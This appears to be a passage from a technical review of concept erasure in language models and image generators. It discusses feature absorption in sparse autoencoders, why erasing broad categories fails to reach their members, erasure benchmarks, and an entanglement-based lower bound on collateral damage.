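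Steering is also a different task from erasure. Sakata and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of the old parent's vector and added a new parent's vector, without checking how much of the old one remained. A classifier might still detect Japan in a model that answers "France" after the edit. An experiment on erasure would involve removing the parent without replacing it and then testing for traces of it.

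The edits also had side effects. Sakata and colleagues applied each one to an item that the model had classified correctly and that belonged to neither the old parent nor the new one. Llama 3.1 8B then got 21% of these items wrong with Linear Hierarchical Encoding, 19% with the linear classifier's vectors, and 6% with the averaged vectors, which also steered far less successfully. This measure of side effects would suit an erasure experiment well if researchers reported it separately for each level.

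### When a general feature stays silent

Engineers can also look for concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce each activation accurately while using few directions at once. Each direction has a number, called a feature here, that is above zero only when the autoencoder uses that direction. If a feature stood for exactly one concept, an engineer could erase the concept by switching off the feature.

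Hierarchies complicate this because a feature for mathematics may split into separate features for algebra and geometry when researchers train a larger autoencoder. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple example of this splitting in *A is for Absorption*, where one feature responded to words that start with a lowercase "l" and another to words that start with a capital "L". An engineer who wanted to remove the general concept would have to switch off both features, but that is easy enough once both are known.

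Chanin and colleagues also described a more troublesome problem, which they named feature absorption. Suppose a model represents a corgi as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "animal" and one for "corgi". An autoencoder can reproduce this sum by setting an animal feature and a corgi feature to 1 each, which gives a penalty of 2 if the penalty is the sum of the features. It can also learn a single corgi feature that points along the sum of the two directions. The sum has length √2, so setting this one feature to about 1.41 reproduces the activation equally well with a lower penalty. Training therefore favours a corgi feature that includes "animal", and an animal feature that responds to horses and cats but not to corgis.

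To confirm that hierarchy causes this, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the autoencoder found all four. When one concept appeared only with another, as "corgi" does with "animal", the general feature did not activate whenever the specific one was active. The two concepts outside the hierarchy were unaffected.

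Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One feature responded to most words that start with "s", but not to "short", which had its own feature. Switching off the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. If they removed the starts-with-S direction from the "short" feature beforehand, switching that feature off no longer had much effect. The "short" feature evidently carried the first-letter information that the general feature carried for other words. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and more of it in autoencoders with more features or stronger pressure to use few at once.

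Absorption would make both broad and narrow concepts harder to erase. Switching off the animal feature would not affect corgis, because the feature was already inactive for them, so propagation would be incomplete even though the feature seemed to stand for "animal". Switching off the corgi feature would also remove the animal part of a corgi, and the model might no longer treat a corgi as an animal. That would be too much removal for an engineer who wanted a request for a corgi to produce some other dog.

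These experiments used first letters, which form a hierarchy only in the sense that the word "short" always starts with "s". *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives a more familiar example, in which a feature for Asia does not activate when a feature for India does, but its test of absorption also uses first letters. Absorption rates for animals or places could be quite different.

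Newer autoencoders reduce the problem. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a design that nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones and trains each set to reproduce the activations on its own. A small set has no room for a corgi feature, so its animal feature has to respond to corgis too. On artificial data with parent and child concepts, the nested design avoided the absorption seen in an ordinary autoencoder. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it also greatly reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B and was among the best designs for removing a chosen concept. However, retraining an autoencoder with this design may still produce different features.

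More recent work questions whether the absorbing features are descendants of the general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined which words activate them and found that about half of those words did not start with the letter in question. Each absorbing feature also accounted for only about 1% of the words that the general feature missed. An engineer therefore could not repair an incomplete erasure just by switching off the features for narrower categories. Many features would have to be switched off, and about half of what they respond to would lie outside the target, adding to the collateral damage.

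Subtracting the general direction from the model's activations might work better than switching off features. Absorption arises in the autoencoder. The model's activation for "short" still contains the starts-with-S direction, so a linear classifier can recognise the letter when the general feature is inactive. Subtraction would therefore also affect the words that the feature missed. It would remove less where the model itself represents the general concept weakly, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports for the first letters of some Indonesian verbs. Of 327 such verbs that a classifier recognised and the general feature missed, only seven were cases of absorption.

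## Erasing parent and child categories in image generators

Research on image generators comes closer to testing the question directly, because some experiments have erased both broad categories and single objects. The fullest results come from Saha and colleagues, whose Side Effect Evaluation benchmark covers 79 everyday objects in 11 groups called superclasses, such as vehicles, animals and furniture.

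Each object has 64 prompts, for a total of 5,056, with its name alone or with up to three adjectives for size, colour and material, from "car" to "small red wooden car". Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four images per prompt with each edited model. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to check whether the concept was in the picture. Three models that answer questions about images gave similar results.

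### Single objects and whole superclasses

After Saha and colleagues erased a single object, prompts for that object still produced it in 23% to 35% of images, down from about 92%. The rate was often lower when the prompt was just the object's name. After they erased "cup", for example, the edited models scored only about 8% to 10% on cups. Adjectives seemed to weaken the edits. In one example, every method stopped the model from drawing "a bird" but not "a red bird". Accuracy on the concepts that were meant to be preserved also fell, from about 92% to between 53% and 68%.

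Saha and colleagues then erased superclasses and requested images of their members, using prompts with and without adjectives. The table shows how often CLIP still recognised the erased superclass in the images.

| Erased superclass | Before erasure | After erasure, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Outdoor | 91% | 89–93% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
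| Sports | 88% | 81–85% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Furniture | 97% | 89–97% |
| Electronic | 86% | 79–81% |
| Appliance | 91% | 88–91% |
| Indoor | 86% | 57–62% |

In eight of the 11 superclasses, the rate stayed near or above 80% with every method. Some of the 11 names, such as "indoor" and "sports", describe a place or an activity rather than a superordinate concept in the usual sense. For the clearest superordinates (vehicle, animal, food, furniture and appliance), the rate averaged over the six methods fell by less than five percentage points. Four of the six edited models scored slightly higher on animals than the unedited model.

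The edits did affect the superclass names themselves. In Saha and colleagues' example images, all the methods stopped the model from drawing food when the prompt asked for "food", but "a large pizza" still produced a pizza. The main problem is therefore that the erasure does not extend from a superclass to its subclasses.

### Did the edits remove a concept or a word?

An erased superclass still appeared in 57% to 97% of images, while an erased object still appeared in only 23% to 35%. This gap could mean that the edits suppress words, rather than that broad concepts are much harder to remove, because the prompts in the two tests also differ. Every prompt for an erased object contains the object's name, but prompts for an erased superclass almost never contain the superclass's name ("sports ball" is an exception). For example, a model that has erased "car" and a model that has erased "vehicle"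 both receive the prompt "a red car", which contains the erased word only in the first case.

The mathematics of closed-form editing makes this plausible. Suppose an engineer wants the text vector c for "vehicle" to produce a new output v. The smallest change to the old matrix W₀ that achieves this is

W = W₀ + (v − W₀c)cᵀ / |c|²

If another text vector has the same length as c, its output moves by the amount c's output moves, multiplied by the cosine between the two vectors. For example, if the cosine with "vehicle" were 0.9 for "red vehicle" and 0.3 for "car", their outputs would move 90% and 30% as far as the output for "vehicle". The fact that a car is a vehicle affects the edit only through this similarity. Real methods add terms to protect other concepts, but they also start from the target's text vector.

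An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the level of the target and the presence of its name independently:

| Target | Prompt contains the target's name | Prompt does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| animal | "a dog, which is an animal" | "a dog" |
| dog | "a corgi dog" | "a corgi" |

The target should survive more often in the top row of both columns if only breadth matters, and in the right-hand column of both rows if only the word matters. Saha and colleagues' benchmark covers the top-right cell and, with adjectives in place of breeds, the bottom-left one. The right-hand column could also include synonyms and descriptions. These could be collected with the method in *CRCE* (2025), which has a language model list expressions that refer to the target and rate how certain each link is.

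Amara and colleagues provide some results for the bottom-right cell. In their benchmark, EraseBench, they erased "cat" from Stable Diffusion and then asked for a tabby or a British shorthair. Four of their methods also appear in Saha and colleagues' experiments, which allows a rough comparison:

| Method | Tabby, after erasing "cat" | British shorthair, after erasing "cat" | Animals, after erasing "animal" |
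|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| UCE | 56% | 64% | 95% |
| ESD | 38% | 47% | 94% |
| MACE | 18% | 45% | 90% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 37% | 93% |

Erasing "cat" removed tabbies and British shorthairs far more often than erasing "animal" removed animals. Word suppression alone cannot explain that difference, because none of these prompts needs to contain the target's name. The difference fits the prediction from research on human categories that erasing superordinate concepts would propagate poorly.

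Other targets in EraseBench also suggest that it matters less than one might expect whether a kind's name contains the erased word. Amara and colleagues erased "goat" and "seal" and asked for three kinds of each, such as "Nubian goat" and "harbor seal", whose names contain the erased word. Averaged over their five methods, accuracy on these six kinds fell from 87% to 31%. For tabby and British shorthair, whose names don't contain "cat", it fell from about 95% to 34%. This comparison is too small to settle the question, and the scores are noisy. For example, accuracy on "seal" itself rose after three of the methods erased it.

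For narrower targets such as "emerald", Amara and colleagues also wrote prompts that described the target without naming it, in this case as a deep green gemstone. Receler reduced accuracy on these descriptions from 92.8% to 20.4%, while accuracy on the names fell to 4.2%. After erasure, the descriptions still produced the target more often than the names did, but most failed to produce it. MACE and AdvUnlearn showed a similar pattern.

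Leaving the name out of the prompt made more difference for artists. ESD reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 15.1% on prompts that named an artist, but only from 80.7% to 61.9% on prompts that described the artist's style. Suppression of the name may therefore explain more of the effect for some kinds of concept than for others.

Semantic Surgery shows the problem of word recognition more directly. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged, checks the prompt for words that resemble the target and subtracts a matching direction from the prompt's text vectors. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model set to erase "mammal" that still draws a poodle, because "poodle" does not resemble "mammal" closely enough to trigger the edit.

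To solve this, they look the words up in WordNet. If the prompt contains a descendant of the target, the method subtracts the direction for that descendant. It ignores very general ancestors, such as "object", so that it does not treat cars and apples as related. It also checks compound nouns as a whole, because otherwise a request to erase mammals would remove the "bat" from "baseball bat". On Saha and colleagues' benchmark, these changes and a step that protects the rest of the picture reduced the average evasion score from 29.5 to 10.0.

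This result suggests that Semantic Surgery propagates erasure poorly largely because it fails to recognise the members of a category. But the new method erases "poodle" itself whenever someone asks for one, so the result does not show that a single edit to "mammal" could also remove poodles.

### Broad labels are easier to satisfy

Saha and colleagues' scoring method may also have exaggerated the difference between levels. An image counts as evading the erasure of "vehicle" if the classifier still detects a vehicle in it. If the edit turned a car into a bus, the image would count as a failure to erase "vehicle" but a success in erasing "car".

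The unedited model's scores suggest that this matters. It scored only 38% for beds but 97% for furniture. Beds are one of six kinds of furniture in the benchmark, each with the same number of prompts. Even if every image of the other five kinds counted as furniture, at least 82% of the bed images must have counted too for the average to reach 97%. If the two tests used the same images, many bed images that failed as beds passed as furniture.

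The comparison between cats and animals has the same weakness. A tabby that turned into a ginger cat might no longer count as a tabby, but a dog that turned into a wolf would still count as an animal. Experimenters could correct for this by scoring every image twice, for the specific member in the prompt and for the erased superclass. If only the first score fell, the edit would have damaged or replaced individual members without removing the superclass.

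### Easy and hard objects at the same level

Erasure can work much better on some objects than on others at about the same level of the hierarchy. Saha and colleagues list the three easiest objects to erase (fork, bed and toaster) and the three hardest (car, couch and teddy bear). All six are roughly basic-level concepts, although a teddy bear could also be classed as a subordinate kind of toy. The unedited model scored about 38% on the easy objects and 96% on the hard ones, so the raw scores are not comparable. The last two columns therefore show the share of the original accuracy that remained after erasure.

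| Method | Easy objects, accuracy after | Hard objects, accuracy after | Easy objects, share left | Hard objects, share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 10% | 35% | 27% | 36% |
| RECE | 13% | 71% | 35% | 74% |
| MACE | 16% | 71% | 43% | 73% |
| SPM | 24% | 84% | 62% | 87% |

The difference shrinks when accuracy is measured as a share of each object's original accuracy, but with RECE the hard objects still kept about twice as large a share as the easy ones. The gap is smallest with UCE, so the effect of an object's difficulty also depends on the erasure method. Other pairs would differ less, because Saha and colleagues picked the most extreme objects out of 79.

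A concept that the model already draws poorly may be easier to damage. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased one concept at a time and measured the effect on up to 25 others from the ImageNet image collection. Every erasure damaged two of these others, "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small shelter for bells). The unedited model had produced recognisable images of them only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most of the rest.

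This gives some support to the idea that well-established concepts are harder to remove. Frequency in the training pictures does not obviously explain the list, since cars and couches may be common there but beds and forks presumably are too. If an experiment erased only one concept per level, a difference between two particular objects could easily look like a difference between levels. Avoiding this would require many targets at each level, matched for how well the unedited model draws them.

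### Erasing the members as well

If erasing "vehicle" leaves cars intact, an engineer could erase "car" as well. Saha and colleagues tried something similar one level lower in the hierarchy. They erased an object together with its 63 adjective phrases, such as "red couch" and "large couch", taking the phrases either all at once or one after another.

Erasing the concepts one after another (progressive erasure) removed the target more effectively than erasing them all at once. After simultaneous erasure, the edited models still drew couches and teddy bears. After progressive erasure, none drew a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE still produced objects that looked like couches. One possible reason is that a single edit has to meet many constraints at once, while each step in a sequence only has to remove what is left. The sequence may also change the weights more in total. Saha and colleagues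 did not compare how much the two approaches damaged other concepts, and progressive erasure may have done more damage.

Amara and colleagues found that erasing a concept together with its synonyms and close variants distorts images of similar concepts less than erasing it alone. They scored these images on a scale where higher numbers mean fewer visible distortions. The average was 78.3 when they erased the target with its synonyms and variants, 71.9 when they erased it alone, and 71.4 when they erased it with unrelated concepts.

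Neither experiment erased all the members of a superordinate category. To erase every kind of vehicle, an engineer would have to list them first and might miss some. Erasing enough members can also damage the whole category, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep it.

### When erasing children damages the parent

Tu, Li and colleagues document this damage in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*. As they erased more celebrities from Stable Diffusion, the model became visibly worse at drawing an ordinary "person". Some methods also stopped producing coherent pictures of a "bird" after erasing many kinds of bird. This is collateral damage, since a model that has lost macaws and peacocks should still be able to draw a sparrow. (Celebrities are individuals, not subordinate categories, but the relation to "person" is similar.)

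A likely reason is that the children share features with their parent. Each edit is meant to remove what is distinctive about one celebrity, but it may also slightly weaken the features all faces share. One edit might do little harm, but 30 of them push the shared features in the same direction.

Tu and colleagues designed their grouped method to prevent this. They cluster the targets by similarity and use a language model to name each group's parent, so "jay", "macaw" and "bald eagle" are grouped under "bird". Training reduces the model's attention to the target's name in the part of the picture where the target appears. Ordinary training on the rest of the picture protects image quality.

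The parent's protection comes from a restriction on the edit. The method leaves the original matrix W in place and adds the product of two smaller matrices, A and B. For a text vector h, the output becomes

o = Wh + ABh

B determines which parts of h can affect the edit's output, and A determines how they affect it. Tu and colleagues choose B so that it filters out the directions used by the parent's text vectors, then freeze B and train only A.

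As an invented example, suppose "bird" is (1, 0), "macaw" is (1, 0.5), and B returns only the second number. Then Bh is 0 for "bird" and 0.5 for "macaw", so training A can change the output for "macaw" but not for "bird". This resembles subtracting a parent's concept vector from its child's and editing only the remainder, and it has the same limitation when the two vectors are almost identical.

To test the method, Tu and colleagues erased 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together. The table shows the results for objects. The last column gives a CLIP score, which measures how well images of the parent categories match their names. Higher scores are better.

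| Method | Erased objects still recognised | Other objects still recognised | Parent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 1.3% | 7.6% | 22.05 |
| UCE | 7.8% | 47.9% | 24.81 |
| MACE | 9.2% | 50.6% | 25.51 |
| SPM | 65.0% | 63.5% | 26.00 |
| Tu and colleagues' method | 4.2% | 65.0% | 26.09 |

ESD-u, a version of ESD, removed the targets most thoroughly but ruined almost everything else. SPM protected the parents about as well as the grouped method did, but mainly because it erased little. The grouped method had the best combination of scores. The comparison does not include the unedited model, so it is hard to say how much of the parents' original quality the grouped method kept.

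The damage also grew with the number of targets. When Tu and colleagues erased 20 objects instead of 10, MACE's parent score fell from 26.58 to 25.93, and its accuracy on the objects to keep fell from 92.9% to 79.9%. With their own method, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 82.5%, but the parent score rose from 26.97 to 27.35. Erasing more birds should not make a model better at drawing birds, so small differences in this score may not be meaningful.

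The hierarchy may contribute less than the method's name suggests. In a separate comparison, the parent score was 25.19 when training could change both A and B. It rose to 26.08 when Tu and colleagues froze a random B, and to 26.21 when they froze a B chosen to ignore the parent. Most of the improvement therefore came from limiting what the edit could change rather than from using the hierarchy. Grouping the targets had a clearer practical benefit, reducing the method's parameters from 28.5 MB to 7.1 MB. Without grouping, the parent score was only slightly lower, at 25.98.

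These experiments show that erasing enough narrow concepts can harm the broader concept above them. They do not show whether erasing one subordinate concept harms its parent more than erasing one basic-level concept does. A comparison would have to erase the same number of concepts at each level, because even minor damage from each edit can add up.

### Basic-level and narrower targets in EraseBench

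EraseBench comes closer to such a comparison, although Amara and colleagues did not design it for this purpose. One group of tests uses mostly basic-level targets, such as "cat", "dog" and "horse". The "subset-superset" tests include narrower targets, such as "cocker spaniel", "goldfish" and "latte". In both groups, the researchers erased one concept at a time and tested similar concepts that should have survived. These included the tiger and lynx for "cat", and the poodle and golden retriever for "cocker spaniel".

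The table shows the share of the unedited model's accuracy that remained, for the three methods with complete scores in both groups.

| Method | Basic-level group: target | Narrower group: target | Basic-level group: similar concepts | Narrower group: similar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 9% | 5% | 77% | 40% |
| MACE | 18% | 17% | 78% | 73% |
| AdvUnlearn | 10% | 9% | 76% | 65% |

All three methods removed the narrower targets at least as completely as the basic-level ones, but removing them did more damage to similar concepts. This is what human categories would lead us to expect if subordinate concepts are easy to suppress but hard to separate from their siblings. With MACE, however, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

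The two groups are also poorly matched. The narrower group includes "lemon" and "crocodile", which are arguably basic-level concepts, and some comparison concepts are closer to their targets than others. For example, a poodle may look more like a cocker spaniel than a tiger looks like a house cat. If so, the result could reflect how much the concepts overlap rather than their level in the hierarchy.

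When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar concepts such as "tiger" and "panther" to a list to preserve, images of those animals improved but still had distortions. As the list grew, cats began to reappear. Because protecting more concepts weakened the erasure, an experimenter comparing levels of the hierarchy would need to keep the list equally demanding at each level.

### Redirecting a target to its parent

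Some methods replace the target concept with an anchor concept from higher in the category hierarchy, so that a request for "grumpy cat" produces an ordinary cat. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes an earlier method that similarly redirects "Van Gogh" to "painting".

A parent is a convenient anchor because it gives the model a definite goal and usually produces a sensible picture. *SuMa* (2025) argues that pushing a model away from a target without a replacement is more likely to disturb unrelated concepts. It also gives evidence that general concepts can be close replacements. When the researchers trained a new text vector to represent "grumpy cat", it first represented cats in general, and a vector for the robot R2D2 first represented robots. These early vectors were much closer to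 the target than the ordinary word for the broader category, so redirecting the target to them required a smaller change to the weights.

Lee and colleagues trained only the first block of the text encoder, moving the encoder's final output for the target towards either its parent category's representation or a random vector. On a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, the parent version stopped the target from appearing in 96.2% of cases, compared with 93.2% for the random version. Accuracy on other objects was almost the same, at 97.8% and 98.2% respectively. The parent version also trained for fewer rounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using a parent, but redirecting to a parent did not appear to make erasure less effective.

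A sibling may be a better replacement for an erased concept than its parent. Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements for each of five targets. For "English springer", a breed of dog, these were a synonym, two similar concepts, the parent "dog", two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. The synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but barely removed the target. The unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the replacements that still removed the target, a closely related concept, such as another spaniel for the springer, did the least damage in all five cases.

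The parent can also fail as an anchor if people usually picture the target when they think of the parent. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) advises against replacing "dog" with "pet", because a picture of a pet is very likely to show a dog. It recommends replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "tower", since most towers don't look like the Eiffel Tower. The two examples differ in more than category level, but they suggest that redirecting to a parent will often work better for a narrow or unusual target than for a typical basic-level one.

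Even a narrow anchor can cause problems, as "cat" did for individual breeds in *UnHype*. Amara and colleagues tried "Post-Impressionism" as an anchor for Van Gogh and "internet meme" for grumpy cat, but neither consistently prevented damage to similar concepts.

Redirecting a concept to its parent may not erase it at the top of the hierarchy. The parent of "animal" could be "living thing", but a picture of a living thing might still show an animal. An engineer would probably have to choose an anchor outside the category, such as "landscape", which would require a larger change. If an experimenter redirected "corgi" to "dog" but "animal" to "landscape", any difference in damage could come from the anchors instead of the targets' levels. Using an empty prompt as the anchor at every level would remove the difference in wording, but the distance from target to anchor might still vary. Testing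 several anchors for each target would show how much the result depends on the anchor.

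## Overlap with neighbouring concepts as a rival predictor

Concepts at the same level of a hierarchy can share very different amounts of their representation with other concepts, so overlap may predict collateral damage better than level does. Erasure tends to harm close relatives most. After Saha and colleagues erased "cup", every edited model drew a recognisable wine glass less than half the time, down from over 90% before the edit. Bui and colleagues found that damage stays mostly among related concepts, and that erasing one concept can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first.

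In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a number that an engineer can calculate before erasing anything. They argue that it sets a minimum on the damage any erasure method must cause.

### The entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues record the activations of one cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion, halfway through denoising, and average them over the picture. Each prompt then gives one point. A concept's activation region is the set of points from all prompts whose pictures contain the concept, and the researchers enlarge it by a radius ρ so that nearby points count too. The entanglement coefficient κ is

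κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy) / (volume of the target's region)

It is 0 if the target shares none of its region and 1 if it shares all of it.

Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples because nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions. They use the same 50 prompt templates for every concept and change only the concept's name. For each target, they consider ten plausible neighbours and keep those whose average activation is close to the target's. They set ρ to the median distance between pairs of the target's points. Their estimate of κ is the share of the target's points that lie within ρ of a neighbour's point.

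Because the concepts share prompt templates, the estimate largely compares the effect of changing the name with the effect of changing the rest of the prompt. "A horse in a field" counts as overlap if it is closer to "a mare in a field" than two horse prompts usually are to each other.

The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. This order was fairly stable across layers and denoising steps, but the values were not. The estimate for castle was 0.77 early in denoising and 0.20 late, and between 0 and 0.39 in different layers.

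One of the stability checks also looks inconsistent. Castle reportedly keeps its score of 0.27 when a stricter cut-off leaves it with one neighbour, but no single neighbour covers more than 12% of its points.

### A lower limit on collateral damage

The main theorem says that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Besides κ, it has three symbols:

- ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
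- γ is a ceiling on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts, on average.
- L is the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change when an activation moves by one unit.

The proof has three steps:

1. A prompt that used to produce the target must now produce it with a chance of at most ε. Its chance has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so its activation has moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
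2. Other concepts occupy a share κ of the target's region, and their prompts in that shared part must move at least as far.
3. If a share κ of all prompts for other concepts falls in the shared part, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/L.

Wang and colleagues estimated L at about 0.174 by comparing pairs of prompts. If an edit leaves a 5% chance of drawing the target, activations in the target's region must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5 units. The minimum average movement for other concepts is then 4.9 units for dog and 1.5 for castle. This minimum is zero only if κ is zero or the edit does not work at all.

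### Two different shares

The third step is weak because κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts occupy, while the average depends on the share of other concepts' prompts that fall inside that region. These two shares can be very different. Every corgi is a dog, so "dog" occupies the whole corgi region and κ for "corgi" is 1. But if only 2% of dog prompts produce corgis, erasing "corgi" has to move only about that 2%.

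In an appendix, Wang and colleagues close this gap by also assuming that the share of other prompts in the overlap is at least κ. This is hard to believe given their own set-up. The average weights every other concept equally, and their classifier uses 65 labels, which leaves 64 other concepts. Horse has seven neighbours, and the researchers say that its overlap with anything else is negligible. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the horse region, the share would be only 7/64, or 11%, while the assumption requires 81%. The same calculation gives at most 8% for dog and 9% for castle, so a corrected limit need not be higher for dog.

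The experiments average over the neighbours alone, which makes the assumption more plausible. It would still require knowing how much of each neighbour's region lies inside the target's region, and κ does not measure this.

A smaller problem is that the enlarged region includes points that are near the target's region but not in it. A donkey prompt near the horse region may have had only a moderate chance of producing a horse, so it doesn't have to move as far. For such prompts, the theorem's smoothness assumption guarantees a movement of only (1 − ε)/L − ρ, not (1 − ε)/L.

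The basic idea still holds despite these objections, because an edit that changes every activation in a shared area will affect whatever else uses that area. But the theorem does not establish that the damage must grow in proportion to κ, so the case for κ depends on the experiments.

### Thirteen methods and ten targets

Wang and colleagues erased their five targets from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 13 methods. They measured neighbour preservation, the accuracy on the neighbours as a percentage of the unedited model's. Averaged over the targets, no method removed the target from more than 90% of images while keeping neighbour preservation above 80%. TRUST, which retrains selected neurons, came fairly close, with 94.2% removal and 76.4% neighbour preservation. SEOT, which edits the prompt's text vectors, reached 85.1% neighbour preservation but still drew the target for 24.5% of prompts that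 only hinted at it, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack.

STEREO searches for text vectors that bring the target back and then suppresses those as well. It was at the other extreme, removing nearly all of every target, so differences in how well it worked cannot explain differences in damage. The table includes five targets that the researchers added later to fill the gap between castle and cat.

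| Target | κ | Target removed | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 100% | 32% | 96% |
| Snake | 0.37 | 100% | 25% | 96% |
| Fish | 0.52 | 100% | 23% | 38% |
| Tree | 0.63 | 100% | 27% | 32% |
| Butterfly | 0.66 | 100% | 19% | 68% |
| Cat | 0.77 | 93% | 28% | 90% |
| Horse | 0.81 | 100% | 15% | 27% |
| Bear | 0.82 | 99.5% | 14% | 77% |
| Car | 0.83 | 99% | 16% | 75% |
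| Dog | 0.89 | 100% | 2% | 64% |

Among the original five targets, preservation fell with every increase in κ, from 31.96% for castle to 1.81% for dog. The relation was weaker among the five added targets. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that preservation always falls as κ rises, and 0 would mean no relation. For the added targets, it was −0.7 for STEREO and ESD, −0.4 for EraseDiff and −0.2 for SalUn. When Wang and colleagues averaged the four methods, preservation again fell with every increase in κ, but only from 65.0% for snake to 58.8% for car, even though κ more than doubled.

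Combining all ten targets gives −0.81 for STEREO, −0.53 for SalUn, −0.33 for EraseDiff and −0.15 for ESD. κ therefore seems to predict damage well for STEREO, the most aggressive method, and poorly for ESD, the gentlest. ESD preserved neighbours best (93.5%) when the target was dog, which has the highest κ, but this may be partly because it removed only 75% of dogs.

After STEREO erased fish, tree or horse, the model lost most of its ability to draw unrelated things such as a cactus or a jellyfish, not just the target's neighbours. The difference between the last two columns is largest for snake and castle, the two targets with the lowest κ. The comparison is limited for dog, because its neighbours' scores could hardly have fallen further, but it gives no sign that a high κ makes neighbours lose more than unrelated concepts.

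The researchers also measured how far the neighbours' activations moved. With STEREO, the average distance was 75.9 for castle and between 233 and 257 for the four animals, almost exactly in proportion to κ. However, they measured κ in one layer and movement in another. In the layer where they measured movement, κ was 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, yet cat's neighbours moved three times as far. With that layer's values of κ, the rank correlation drops from 0.90 to 0.60.

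The results on newer models are suggestive but limited. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, κ was 0.65 for cat, 0.72 for castle and 0.92 for dog, and ESD preserved 90.9%, 85.0% and 77.1% of their neighbours. Preservation fell as κ rose, as predicted, but three targets would fall in that order by chance one time in six. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, κ was much lower for castle than for cat, yet ESD still did more damage to castle's neighbours.

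Wang and colleagues could not test κ on FLUX, a generator with a different design, because their substitute measure was close to 1 even for an airplane and a teapot. Erasure still harmed neighbouring concepts on FLUX. ESD preserved only 36% to 41% of them, compared with at least 95% of unrelated concepts.

Where separate results exist for each target, only three combinations of method and target removed over 90% of the target and preserved over 80% of its neighbours. Two were for castle and one was for snake.

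### Neighbours that ought to disappear

Neighbour preservation treats every lost neighbour as damage. But when the target is "dog", losing labradors is correct propagation. Sorting the neighbours by their relation to the target shows how often this problem arises:

| Target | Descendants | Other neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | none | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |
| Snake | seven kinds of snake | none |
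| Fish | eight kinds of fish | none |
| Tree | six kinds of tree | none |
| Butterfly | five kinds of butterfly | moth, dragonfly |
| Cat | kitten | lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Horse | pony, mare, stallion, foal | donkey, zebra, mule |
| Bear | grizzly, panda, polar bear, cub | koala |
| Car | convertible, coupe, hatchback, minivan, sedan, SUV | van |
| Dog | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | none |

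Some of these choices are debatable, because a keep is part of a castle, a fortress is arguably a broader category, and a tiger is a cat in the wider sense. Even so, about 46 of the 63 neighbours are descendants.

In the original five targets, the proportion of descendants rises in the same order as κ: none of six for castle, one of five for cat, four of seven for horse, four of five for bear and all five for dog. The perfect ranking for STEREO could therefore reflect correct propagation just as well as entanglement.

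The added targets help to separate the two explanations. All the neighbours of snake, fish and tree are descendants, yet STEREO preserved 23% to 27% of them, compared with 2% for dog. Across all ten targets, preservation has a rank correlation of only about −0.3 with the proportion of descendants, compared with −0.81 with κ. Overlap still predicts the loss of neighbours better, but much of that loss is not damage.

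Wang and colleagues do not report the damage to each neighbour separately, but their averages limit how well the siblings could have survived. STEREO preserved an average of 14.71% across horse's seven neighbours. Even if it preserved none of the four descendants, the three siblings (donkey, zebra and mule) could have averaged at most 34%. By the same reasoning, cat's four wild relatives could have averaged at most 35%. Castle's neighbours, none of which is a kind of castle, averaged 32%. STEREO therefore damaged siblings substantially, but possibly no more for horse and cat than for castle, even though κ is three times as high for horse and cat.

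Overlap seems to come more from a concept's descendants than from its other neighbours. Mare covers 78% of horse's points, pony 72%, stallion 66% and foal 38%, compared with 41% for donkey, 30% for zebra and 22% for mule. Mare and pony alone give the full κ of 0.81. The measure can also count synonyms, as with "sunglasses", which scored 0.99 with neighbours that included "shades".

For snake, fish and tree, neighbour preservation measures how far erasure failed to spread to kinds of the erased category. ESD removed "fish" from 94.5% of the images generated from prompts for one, but salmon, trout and the other kinds kept 79% of their original accuracy. In Saha and colleagues' benchmark, erasing a superclass failed to erase its members, and the same may therefore be true of some categories nearer the basic level.

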